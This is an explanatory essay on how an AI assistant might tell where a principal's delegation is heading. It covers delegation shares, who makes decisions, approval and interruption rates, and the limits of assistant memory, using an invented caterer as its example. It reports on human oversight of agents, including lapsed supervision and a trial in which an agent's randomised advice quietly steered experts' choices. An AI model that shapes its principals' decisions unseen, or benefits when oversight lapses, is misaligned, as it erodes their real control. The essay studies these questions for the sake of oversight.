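# How an AI assistant could know where a principal's delegation is heading

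## The question and the terms it needs

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks. A large language model is software that has learned to produce text by processing vast amounts of it. Early assistants mostly answered questions, but current ones also send messages, edit files, run other software and make purchases, and people and firms now give them work that an employee would once have done. They usually give it one request at a time. Each request may be small and sensible, but a few months of them can add up to a large transfer of control. This can happen without anyone deciding on the transfer as a whole, or because someone decided on it and never mentioned it. The question is whether the assistant that receives the requests could tell where they are heading. No one has solved this problem, and much of the difficulty is that little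 of the evidence reaches the assistant.

### Who delegates, and what changes hands

An assistant's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word in much the same way and lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users who type in requests. For a small business that uses an assistant directly, the principal that matters is the owner or the firm.

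Delegation means handing over a task, or the decisions within it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish it from splitting a job into parts, because whoever delegates also passes on authority and responsibility. The decisions are easy to overlook. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) examines an agent that can organise messages, fetch files and trigger actions in other programs. It gives the example of a user who asks the agent to summarise the day's messages and decide which to answer first. The request looks clerical, but it leaves the agent to judge what is relevant, what is urgent and which people come first.

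In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI: a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while a manager signs off every decision. The number of decisions a manager signs off therefore doesn't show how much control has moved to the system.

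How closely the principal watches matters too. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 695 documented incidents and found that what a person could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the agent completed between points of human involvement. The same model on the same task could fail differently under different settings. In some incidents where agents worked with high autonomy, supervision had lapsed while the system was still performing as expected, so the results gave nobody a reason to look harder. Incident databases collect failures, so they cannot show how often people relax their checks and come to no harm.

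A run of delegation is the series of requests that one principal makes, across all tools, over weeks or months. Its trajectory is how much the principal delegates and how closely they supervise, as both change over time, including in the future.

### Why the trajectory matters

Much of the interest in trajectories comes from an argument about whole societies. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing it. Machines become the more competitive choice for one function after another, and each replacement can make sense to whoever makes it. But they argue that institutions have served human interests only because they needed human participation, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens.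 They doubt that noticing the process would be enough to stop it, because people who refuse to use AI lose ground to those who use it, and the pressure in one domain spreads to others. A request to an assistant is about the smallest step in such a process. Each request may look fine on its own, so someone has to look at the whole series.

Current assistants are poorly placed to do that. Tomašev and his co-authors borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. In current AI systems, they write, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model complies with any request that doesn't trigger a hard rule. They worry about chains of agents in which each passes a slightly wrong instruction to the next. A series of requests spread over months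 has the same weakness, because every request can stay well inside the zone.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios for societies extend present trends and count only the feedback that reinforces them, leaving out the conflict and collective action that have redirected earlier technologies. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and give reasons for expecting it to fail. But the objection also matters for a single principal, whose trend toward delegating more can reverse. A firm that hands over more work every month may take half of it back after one badly wrong invoice.

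Heavy delegation is not bad in itself. Anthropic treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, and many business owners would gladly hand off all their invoicing. A forecast would be useful mainly because the principal, busy with the next request, may not be tracking where the delegation is heading either.

### Dana's six months

In an invented example, Dana runs a catering firm and uses an AI assistant for some of the office work. In six successive months she sends it 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30 requests. The early requests are about invoices, later ones are about which suppliers to choose, and the last are about prices.

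That makes 120 requests, rising by four a month, with three times as many in the last month as in the first. Suppose, generously, the assistant has this tally exactly right. It might then hope to know the run's level (how much Dana delegates now), its direction (which way that is moving) or its destination (where it will end up). These are easy to confuse, and each takes more evidence than the one before.

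The level is how much of her work Dana currently hands to AI. The natural measure is the delegation share, *p*, which is the number of tasks she delegates in a period divided by the total number of tasks to be done. The assistant knows that she made thirty requests in the sixth month, but not how many tasks there were in total. With each request counted as one task, *p* is 1/2 if the firm had 60 tasks that month and 1/20 if it had 600.

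Identifying a direction requires measurements from at least two periods, made in the same way. A delegation share of 0.4 in a single month could be part of a rise from 0.1 or a fall from 0.8. Dana's requests are plainly increasing, but her delegation share may not be, because the count can grow while the share stays the same. Direction also covers supervision, and the monthly counts don't show whether Dana checks the work more or less than she used to.

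The destination is the share at which the run finally settles, together with who makes which decisions by then. To predict it, the assistant needs the past figures and some account of why they are changing. If Dana's line continues, there will be 54 requests in the twelfth month, but six points on a straight line do not show whether it will continue, flatten or turn back. The same six numbers could come from a planned handover, in which Dana follows a plan she has had from the start, or from drift, in which the requests grow step by step towards no end that anyone intended.

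The gap between these kinds of knowledge also shows up in real data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They have a usable answer about the level. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common when people talked about relationships or lifestyle.

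The evidence on direction comes from a different set of conversations, which users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common in that set, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the mix of people who send feedback may also have shifted, or users may have come to trust AI more, and these explanations can't be separated using the data. A forecast would depend on which is right. If new models caused the rise, the next release might push the figure up again, whereas a one-off change in who sends feedback would not.

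All of this concerns large groups of users. Privacy restrictions confined Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. They looked at how delegation developed within a conversation among people who had Claude script or decide value-laden personal matters for them. Most commonly, users came back for guidance at each new decision point without handing over increasingly weighty matters, although a substantial number of conversations did escalate. A user who never escalates within a conversation could still bring a weightier matter each month. That possibility is the one that matters most in a case like Dana's, and single transcripts cannot rule it out.

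### What reaches the assistant

We now have to drop the generous assumption about Dana's tally. An assistant in this position has a small context, an imperfect memory and a partial view of the tools in use, and each of these limits keeps it from seeing a different part of the run.

A context window is all the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to working memory. By mid-2026, the company's leading models had windows of up to a million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The text of Dana's 120 requests alone would fit many times over. But the window also has to hold the invoices and supplier quotes she attaches, and the assistant's replies. Each request, together with its attachments and reply, can average about 8,300 tokens before the window is full. A single long contract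 could use several times that many.

A context window is limited in size, and accuracy and recall also get worse as it fills. For long exchanges, Anthropic recommends compaction, in which software replaces the earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. Chat products can also drop the oldest text as new text arrives. Both methods remove detail from the beginning of the exchange, which the assistant needs as a baseline to compare the sixth month with the first.

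Dana's requests would not all be in one window anyway, because she makes them in different sessions. A session is one continuous exchange, and when it ends the model retains nothing from it. Anything that carries over comes from a memory store, a set of notes or records that the product keeps outside the model and partly feeds back to it in later sessions. These stores are selective. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory does not retain every detail of every conversation and that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response. Claude saves individual topics as the user chats, including the user's role, projects and working style, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reported that before an update in August 2026, Claude's memories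 of past conversations were often fragmented, sometimes by design.

Designers build such stores to help with the next task. A note that Dana likes her invoices short will be useful next week, but a record that she made ten requests one month and fourteen the next probably won't be, so it tends to be lost. Imperfect memory therefore hides change, and an assistant may know Dana's preferences well but have no idea how its work for her differed half a year ago.

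Dana may also use other companies' AI tools, and this assistant's memory does not normally contain what she tells them. Claude can take in memories from rival assistants, but only if the user imports them through a feature that Anthropic still calls experimental. Memory is limited within a single product too. In Claude, each project has its own memory, incognito chats add nothing to memory, and sessions of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, do not use memory when they run on the user's own computer. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories either.

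An assistant with a partial view can't tell how much work Dana has in total, because it doesn't see the tasks she gives to other tools or the ones she still does by hand. A larger context window or a better memory would not help, since the assistant never received this information. The thirty requests of the sixth month might be nearly all of Dana's delegation or a small part of it, and several quite different histories would leave this assistant with the same six numbers.

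## What to measure when delegation changes

Whether Dana is delegating more or less depends on what we count. The assistant in the example had only her monthly requests. Suppose someone who could see the whole office filled in the missing information for the first month and the sixth, which was a busy month for caterers.

| Quantity | First month | Sixth month | What the change suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
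| Requests to the assistant | 10 | 30 | More delegation |
| Delegation share | 10 of 40 tasks (25%) | 30 of 150 tasks (20%) | Less delegation |
| Requests where Dana decided what to do | 9 of 10 (90%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | Control is moving to the assistant |
| Results she used without review | 2 of 10 (20%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | Looser supervision |
| Requests she interrupted or took back | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | Closer supervision |

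All of these figures can be correct at once. Researchers have measured most of these quantities in real use, mainly among programmers, and found the same disagreements.

### Requests and shares

The request count is the easiest number to collect but probably the least useful, because it gives a one-line correction the same weight as a week's work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, and used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users in the sample who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A user whose request count stayed flat over those months could still have handed over far more work. The estimates are rough, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming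 work* (2026) advises readers to treat them as directional.

The message count can even move in the opposite direction from delegation. The first message in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work, and later messages tended to be narrower refinements. Someone who corrects the agent five times adds five to the count, although correcting is a form of supervision. If Dana set up a standing instruction to send all invoices on Fridays, her invoice requests would drop to zero because she had delegated all of the invoicing. Johnston and colleagues expect message counts to become less informative for such reasons. They suggest tracking the complexity of tasks, the agent's running time, the reuse of saved workflows, the number of agents working at once and the output.

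Someone also has to decide what counts as delegation. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* describes a study of Perplexity's Comet browser that counted an interaction as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application. By that rule, Dana delegates nothing when she asks the assistant which supplier to use and places the order herself, even if she always picks the one it recommends.

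The delegation share allows for a growing business, but it depends on whether one counts tasks or time. If Dana's thirty delegated tasks would have taken her ten minutes each and the other 120 took an hour each, she delegated 20% of her tasks but 4% of her working time. If the principal is a firm, the share also depends on how one averages over its staff. Among engineers at organisations that use OpenAI's products, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT, but 88.3% of all the engineers' output tokens combined, because the heaviest users had moved to it. Those percentages compare two AI products and are not delegation shares, but the same gap could appear in any firm where a few people do most of the delegating.

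An average can also hide how delegation is spread across tasks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to have their work with coding agents logged. On average, agents wrote 55.3% of the code that went into the finished projects, but they wrote practically all of it in 41% of sessions and none in 25%. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code rose from under 20% to over 50% within eight months. For a single principal, a delegation share of one half could likewise mean that the assistant does half of every task or all of every second task, and the principal would know very different things about the work in each case.

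### Who makes the decisions

Counting tasks leaves out the decisions made within them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people had with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits a user's files and runs commands.

The researchers used a classifier, a language model with instructions for labelling transcripts. It first listed all the meaningful decisions in a session, then sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). Finally, it attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave the user's share of each type for every session. On average, users made about 70% of the planning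 decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

Measuring planning and execution decisions separately avoids a false trend. In a session with ten of each, a user at the average rates makes seven of the planning decisions and two of the execution decisions, or 45% of the total. In a longer job with ten planning decisions and forty execution decisions, the user makes seven and eight, or 30% of the total. The combined figure falls by a third even though the user's share of each kind hasn't changed. The distinction also fits what people care about. Dana gives up little by letting the assistant lay out an invoice, but a good deal by letting it decide what profit margin to aim for.

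An assistant could count its own actions more easily than it could work out who made each decision. Claude took about eight actions per turn (from the user's message to the point where Claude stops) when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. But the number of actions also rises with the user's expertise. A prompt led to about five actions in sessions where the classifier rated the user a novice at the task, and about twelve where it rated the user an expert. If Dana's requests began to lead to twice as many actions, she might be delegating more, or she might have learned to give better instructions.

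The 70% and 20% figures depend on a model's reading of transcripts, and Anthropic concedes that long sessions are hard to check against human judgment. Transcripts could mislead even a perfect reader, because the person who announces a choice may not be the one who shaped it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin from October 2026, had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants did not know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices.

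Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, but the trial does measure the gap between formal and real authority. The researchers could detect the agent's influence only because they had randomised its advice. In an ordinary log, a principal who agrees because the advice matches their own view looks the same as one who would have agreed with the opposite advice.

### Approval and interruption

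Two reasonable measures of supervision can support opposite conclusions. The clearest case comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions, some in Claude Code and some in software that customers had built on Claude. It could follow whole sessions and compare users by experience only in Claude Code, because Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests that come from customers' software.

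Auto-approval and interruption rates, each taken alone, suggest opposite answers to whether users supervise Claude Code less as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action before taking it, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. This looks like users giving up oversight, since nobody approves the individual steps in a growing share of the work. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it worked, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Interrupting normally requires paying attention, so this increase looks like active supervision.

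The two results are compatible. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it and seldom needs to interrupt. Once the user turns approvals off, interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent partway, so a rise in auto-approval should bring some rise in interruptions. Anthropic interprets the two results as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking each action and instead monitor the work and intervene when something goes wrong.

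That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Some users may have changed a default setting they never liked. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The trend can also depend on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per minute. Suppose beginners' turns last one minute and experienced users' turns last two. Interrupting 5% of the short turns means one interruption in every 20 minutes of the agent's work, and interrupting 9% of the long ones means one in every 22. The rate per turn would have nearly doubled while the rate per minute fell slightly. The Decoder, reporting on the study, took the change to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often, which is also a fair reading, since about 91% of their turns still ran without interruption.

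Interrupting is also different from taking work back. When the researchers had Claude sort a large sample of interruptions by reason, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which leaves the job with Claude. In 7% of cases, users had received enough help to continue on their own, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. So only about one in seven interruptions clearly returned work to the person, and a count of all interruptions would be a poor measure of how often principals reclaim tasks.

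A fall in interventions is also hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better assistant needs less correcting, so fewer corrections point to neglect only if the assistant makes as many mistakes as before. Task complexity also matters. In customers' software, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If Dana moves from delegating invoices to delegating pricing, her supervision may look looser just because pricing is more complex.

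Usage logs from outside Anthropic show a similar split. While all-agent sessions more than doubled in the *SWE-chat* data, the rate at which users interrupted Claude Code stayed stable, at between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns depending on how the person and the agent shared the coding. Users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts with a correction, a rejection or a failure report, and they did so about as often when the agent wrote all the code. In many sessions, these programmers had handed over nearly all the coding but kept objecting to the results. They also kept more of the agent's code in all-agent sessions (65.0%, against 55.9% when both contributed), which Baumann and colleagues note could reflect better output or less scrutiny.

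Programmers may be a poor guide to Dana. They can run code to see whether it works, but Dana has no quick way to test whether she has the right supplier. A click on "approve" also does not prove that anyone read the text. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of AI wears down the skills needed to oversee it. If they are right, Dana could look at as many drafts in the sixth month as in the first but catch fewer of the errors.

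### Scope, oversight and recovery

Much of this confusion comes from looking at one measure at a time. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, propose recording three things together for each task, as a "delegation trace". In their notation the trace of task *t* is *D*ₜ = ⟨*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ⟩:

- Scope (*s*) is how much of the task the person assigns to the AI, and how central that part is to the outcome.
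- Oversight (*o*) is the checking that follows, such as inspecting evidence, revising the AI's work or trying to verify it independently.
- Recovery (*r*) is whether the person notices a problem, interrupts or reverses what the AI has done, and takes back control.

Researchers would record time pressure, the stakes and how competent the AI seems to the user separately from delegation, because these affect delegation but aren't part of it. For example, a person in a hurry may check the AI's work less even though their trust in it hasn't grown.

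The three parts belong together because someone who delegates broadly and steps in promptly may be supervising better than someone who delegates a little and never looks. The Claude Code results would then appear as one pattern, in which people check individual steps less and step in more. Recovery is the hardest part to interpret because a blank may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody noticed a problem.

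Chiatti and colleagues have proposed the trace but have not implemented or validated it. Their experiment measured what people said they would delegate. The 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, each answered seven questions about short videos, for a total of 392 trials. After answering each question, they saw an answer that the researchers presented as an AI's. They then rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4 and chose whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully. They chose to verify in 230 trials, to reject in 114 and to delegate fully in 48.

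When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a stronger form of delegation were about fifteen times as high. Yet in 172 of the 217 trials with high trust, participants still rejected the help or chose to verify it. Delegation also increased over the session in a way that trust did not. After adjustment for trust, each further task multiplied the odds of a stronger choice by 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.45). Over the six steps from the first task to the seventh, that compounds to a factor of about 3.3, with an interval of roughly 1.1 to 9.

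This is thin evidence for a trend that might take months. A session lasted about fifteen minutes, the choices had no consequences, and the experiment cannot separate learning from fatigue or growing comfort with the AI. The early participants all saw the videos in the same order, but the estimate barely changed when the researchers allowed for differences between videos. The result is still a reason not to use trust as a stand-in for delegation. Dana's answers to a monthly questionnaire about how much she trusts the assistant could stay the same while she became more willing to delegate to it.

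### What a log entry needs

Existing logs contain much of the data needed to measure changes in delegation. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 635,886 sessions with coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, contains each session's prompt, the agent's reasoning text, every tool call with its result and the number of tokens used. This is a thorough record of what the agent did, but what the person did is harder to record. The *SWE-chat* logs capture some of it by linking sessions to the code that programmers finally kept. An office assistant will often have no such link, because Dana's final price list may be in a file the assistant never opens.

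For judging direction, a useful entry can be much shorter than these logs. It would contain:

- the date, the version of the assistant and the approval setting, with a note of whether the principal chose that setting or it was the default;
- the kind of task, its rough size in hours of human work, and whether it is a single job or a standing instruction;
- who set the goal, who drew up the options, who recommended one and who chose;
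- any checking that the assistant could observe, with "none" kept distinct from "not visible";
- what happened to the result: whether the principal used it unchanged, corrected it, interrupted the work (and why), took the task back, or did something the assistant could not see.

The entry should record the assistant's recommendation separately because of the trial with the analysts. If it names only the person who chose, decisions that the assistant may have settled will look like Dana's. The entry should also include the assistant's version, since an improved model can reduce corrections without any change in her habits.

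An entry from Dana's sixth month might look like this: "Supplier for summer events; about two hours' work; single job. Dana set the budget. Assistant listed three suppliers and recommended one. Dana chose that one within a minute and asked no questions. Approval required by default. Order not visible." With the date and version added, the entry is about forty words long, so entries for all 120 requests would total roughly 5,000 words, a small fraction of a large context window. They would still not include the firm's total number of tasks unless Dana supplied it.

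## What memory keeps of a long run of requests

The memory features of current assistants keep a much less regular record than such a log. For example, in the third month, Dana asks the assistant to compare two fish suppliers and pick one. In the sixth month, she asks it to set the prices for a wedding menu. Whether the assistant can connect the two requests depends on what its memory has kept of the first.

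### From the conversation to the store

At first, Dana's message, the suppliers' price lists and the assistant's reply are all in the context window. If the conversation runs long, compaction replaces the older part with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep the last few turns word for word and compact the conversation again when it outgrows its first summary. Anthropic suggests that developers write their own summarising instructions if the default summary drops something a later turn needs, but this helps only if they know in advance what that will be. OpenAI describes its own service's compacted record as opaque and not meant for people to read, so a developer couldn't check whether the supplier request was still in it.

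When the session ends, the product normally saves the transcript in Dana's chat history and writes selected points into a separate memory. Anthropic has published the most detail about this for Claude Code. *How Claude remembers your project* lists four kinds of notes that Claude writes for itself: the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find outside information. Claude saves what it decides would be useful in a future conversation, so some sessions add no notes.

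ChatGPT relies on a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which combines many past chats into one picture of the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a stronger version in June 2026. Users no longer have to ask ChatGPT to remember something, as they often did with the first memory feature in 2024. Gemini also builds a profile from past chats. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a summary that lists the major details by category, such as career and interests.

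Any of these systems might keep the name of Dana's fish supplier. They are less likely to record that the assistant chose the supplier, when it did so, or that this was one of eighteen requests that month.

### Updating, deletion and retrieval

Over the next three months, the product may rewrite the note. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT remembers that a user is going to Singapore in July, then changes the memory after the trip to say that the user went there in July 2026. That revision keeps the date, but if Dana changes supplier, the most useful revision is to replace the old name with the new one. Limited space also forces revisions. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of a session, and it reminds Claude to merge or drop stale entries as the index nears that limit.

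A memory can outlast the transcript it came from. If Dana deletes a chat, ChatGPT or Claude may still hold a memory saved from it. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so nobody can go back and count the original sessions. Pausing memory also leaves a gap, because Anthropic says Claude won't add conversations from the pause even after the user turns memory back on. A busy month during a pause would then look like a month without any delegation.

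When Dana asks about the wedding menu, the assistant has to find relevant information. Claude searches past chats with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches stored text and places the passages it finds in the context window. In a common form of RAG, a model converts each stored passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the new request the same way, compares its list with each stored one, and returns the *k* closest matches.

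### Why a trend is harder to recover than a fact

Suppose *k* is 8. The search for the wedding menu returns the eight of Dana's 120 requests that resemble it most, which will mostly be pricing requests from the last month or two. These are the right ones for setting a price but a very poor sample of the half-year, since they include none of the early invoices. If she had asked about an invoice, most of the eight might have come from the first two months. The search also returns eight records whether the store holds 120 or 1,200, so the result doesn't show how many there are.

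Picking eight records at random would remove the bias but wouldn't be enough either. On average, 0.7 of them would come from the first month and 2 from the sixth, and there is a 49% chance that none would come from the first month.

A fact is much easier to recover than a trend. To know who supplies Dana's fish, the assistant needs one record, and if that record is lost, any later mention of the supplier will do. A trend requires dates and counts from every period, and a later mention can't replace a missing count. If an update overwrites the previous supplier, the assistant can still name the current one, but it can't tell that anything has changed. A memory system could therefore get better at recalling current facts while losing the baseline needed to detect a trend.

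An assistant could get around some of this by searching month by month, if the transcripts still exist and the search can filter by date. But a request for menu prices gives it no reason to count last spring's invoices.

### What the benchmarks found

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how much information this process preserves. All use simulated users, partly because real people's records are private and partly because the researchers need to know the right answers in advance.

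The benchmark in *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the longest histories. It contains 15 months of generated activity for each of ten invented people, averaging 1,772 events per person across 16 applications, or about 2.2 million tokens. Each person's circumstances, habits and preferences changed during that time, for reasons such as a change of season or a new job. At the end of each quarter, five memory systems had to fill in a profile of the person as of that date.

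The profiles got worse as the history grew. Between the first checkpoint and the fifth, scores fell by 4.4 points out of 100 for the most stable system and 16.7 for the least stable. Preferences accounted for most of the decline, because people rarely state them and the systems had to infer them from many small actions. Meanwhile, four of the five systems got slightly better at using memory to help the person, for example by setting search filters to suit them. Xie and colleagues explain that later logs often repeat useful facts in other forms, while a profile question may depend on one particular log. So Dana could find the assistant increasingly helpful while its profile of her got worse.

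Accuracy on newly changed preferences depended heavily on how a system stored changes. A-Mem, which revises its existing notes, scored 89% at the second checkpoint but only 39% at the fifth. Two systems that add each new statement beside the old one fell less, from 88% to 63% and from 85% to 59%. Xie and colleagues attribute A-Mem's larger drop to merging, which blurs the old value into the new one. Adding also keeps the old value available for comparison, which helps in working out the direction of change. But A-Mem was the best of the five systems at retaining habits, because each repetition added another linked note.

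The researchers also had a language model sort a sample of 300 failures for each system and type of task. In more than 93% of them, the memory system delivered evidence that was irrelevant, incomplete or ambiguous, including cases where it had blurred or dropped information before any search took place. In the rest, the answering model had everything it needed and still failed, so a better answering model would have fixed few of these failures.

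*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests separately what a system stores and what it can find. The study gave 50 simulated users 31 hidden facts each, 1,550 in total. The assistant helped every user with 31 ordinary tasks, each designed to give the user a natural occasion to reveal one of the facts. An evaluator then tried to reconstruct the facts from the assistant's memory, once with the whole store and once with only the five entries that the system's own search returned.

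On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the systems scored between 0.61 and 0.62 with the whole store and between 0.47 and 0.54 with the five entries. One of the three had kept every conversation word for word, yet with the whole store it scored barely higher than the two that wrote notes. Much of the shortfall from 1 therefore cannot come from poor note-taking, and probably reflects how hard it is to infer such facts from indirect evidence. The further drop of 0.07 to 0.14 comes from having only the entries that the search returns.

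One-off events tied to a particular time were the hardest to recover. With five entries, the four systems with a memory scored 0.23 to 0.35 on these events, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 on users' preferences about how the assistant should help. A system might keep the event but lose its connection with what followed. The first time Dana let the assistant choose a supplier is an event of this kind, and it may be the most informative one in the run. Assistants completed about 99.9% of the tasks even without a memory, so the quality of the help would not have revealed the loss.

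The benchmark that comes nearest to counting is by Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, published in April. It follows ten invented professionals over a week, a month and a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions, and more than a third of the changes to the user's information are updates or deletions. The scoring penalises answers that rely on outdated information:

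score = max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *F*)), where λ = *n*_f / (*n*_p + *n*_f)

Here *P* is the fraction of the required current items that the answer includes, *F* is the fraction of the outdated items that it correctly leaves out, and *n*_p and *n*_f are the numbers of required and outdated items. If a question has four required items and two outdated ones, and the answer includes three required items and one outdated one, then *P* is 0.75, *F* is 0.5 and λ is 1/3. The score is 0.75 − 0.17, or about 0.58.

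Some questions required adding things up across sessions, such as working out how much of a monthly budget was left after several expenses. The best memory system scored 30 out of 100 on these questions with a week of history, 14 with a month and 11 with a quarter. Nothing else the researchers tested scored above 8.5 on the quarterly histories, including language models given as much of the conversation as fit in their context windows. The researchers checked 25 of the best memory system's errors on these questions by hand, and all of them involved incomplete retrieval. In one example, the systems replied vaguely that the user was within budget instead of calculating how much was left.

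Those memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their answers. A current model would do the arithmetic better, but it can't count an expense that the search never returned. Commercial memory has also improved at recalling facts, which is still the easier of the two problems. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures, which rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026.

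Discarding old values as soon as new ones arrive would be a mistake even by the benchmark's own standard, though a developer who worked only to raise scores like these might do it. Uddin and colleagues penalise outdated information in the answer, not in the store, so a system would lose no points for keeping "used supplier A until May" beside "uses supplier B".

Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, argue against rewriting conversations into notes at all. They joined sessions into longer, more mixed conversations and gave them to Mem0, a system that extracts notes. As the conversations grew, Mem0 produced fewer notes with less in them and lost more of the relevant evidence. Their alternative keeps the original text, divides it by topic and searches it. On one benchmark, it beat the strongest rival by 3.3% or 6.8%, depending on which model answered the questions.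 The gain in answering questions is modest, but keeping the original text also lets someone who wants to measure a trend go back and count.

### How much time has passed

To turn a count of requests into a rate, an assistant needs the length of time the count covers. A model does not run between sessions, so it has to infer how much time has passed from text, such as today's date (if the product supplies it) and the dates on old chats and notes.

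An assistant can give a wrong answer because its memory is out of date. In OpenAI's example, a user who has returned from a trip asks for a takeaway that is still open, and the assistant suggests places serving food at five in the morning in Singapore. OpenAI now tests ChatGPT on prompts where the passage of time changes the correct answer. Windows Report lists a figure for "long-term accuracy", apparently from this test, which rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. Because the test is about whether a remembered fact still holds, an assistant could pass it and still be unable to tell whether Dana's last thirty requests took four weeks or ten.

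To measure a trend, the assistant needs the date of each request, but existing timestamps often record when a memory was edited. Claude Code can record when Claude last wrote each memory file, which shows how current the information is. But if Claude made a note about suppliers in the third month and corrected a name in the sixth, the note carries the later date. Gemini's dated history of changes to its memory summary also records when the edits were made.

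### How forgetting creates a trend

Older records have usually had more time to disappear, and this alone can make steady delegation look like rapid growth. Missing records would be fairly harmless if every month lost the same proportion.

Suppose Dana makes 20 requests every month, and each stored record has a probability of 0.8 of surviving each month. After *k* months, the expected number of surviving records from a given month's requests is 20 × 0.8^*k*.

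| Month | Requests made | Records expected to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Five months ago | 20 | 6.6 |
| Four months ago | 20 | 8.2 |
| Three months ago | 20 | 10.2 |
| Two months ago | 20 | 12.8 |
| Last month | 20 | 16.0 |
| This month | 20 | 20.0 |

An assistant that counted its records would conclude that Dana's delegation had grown by 25% a month, tripling in five months. The curve is smooth and every record is genuine, so nothing in the data looks wrong.

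The same distortion affects real trends. If the true number of requests changes by a factor *g* each month and each record survives a month with probability *s*, the number of surviving records changes by a factor *g*/*s*. With *s* at 0.8, a principal who cut her requests by a fifth every month would appear steady. In the original example, where Dana's requests really do rise threefold, from 10 to 30, the store would show a ninefold rise, from about 3 to 30.

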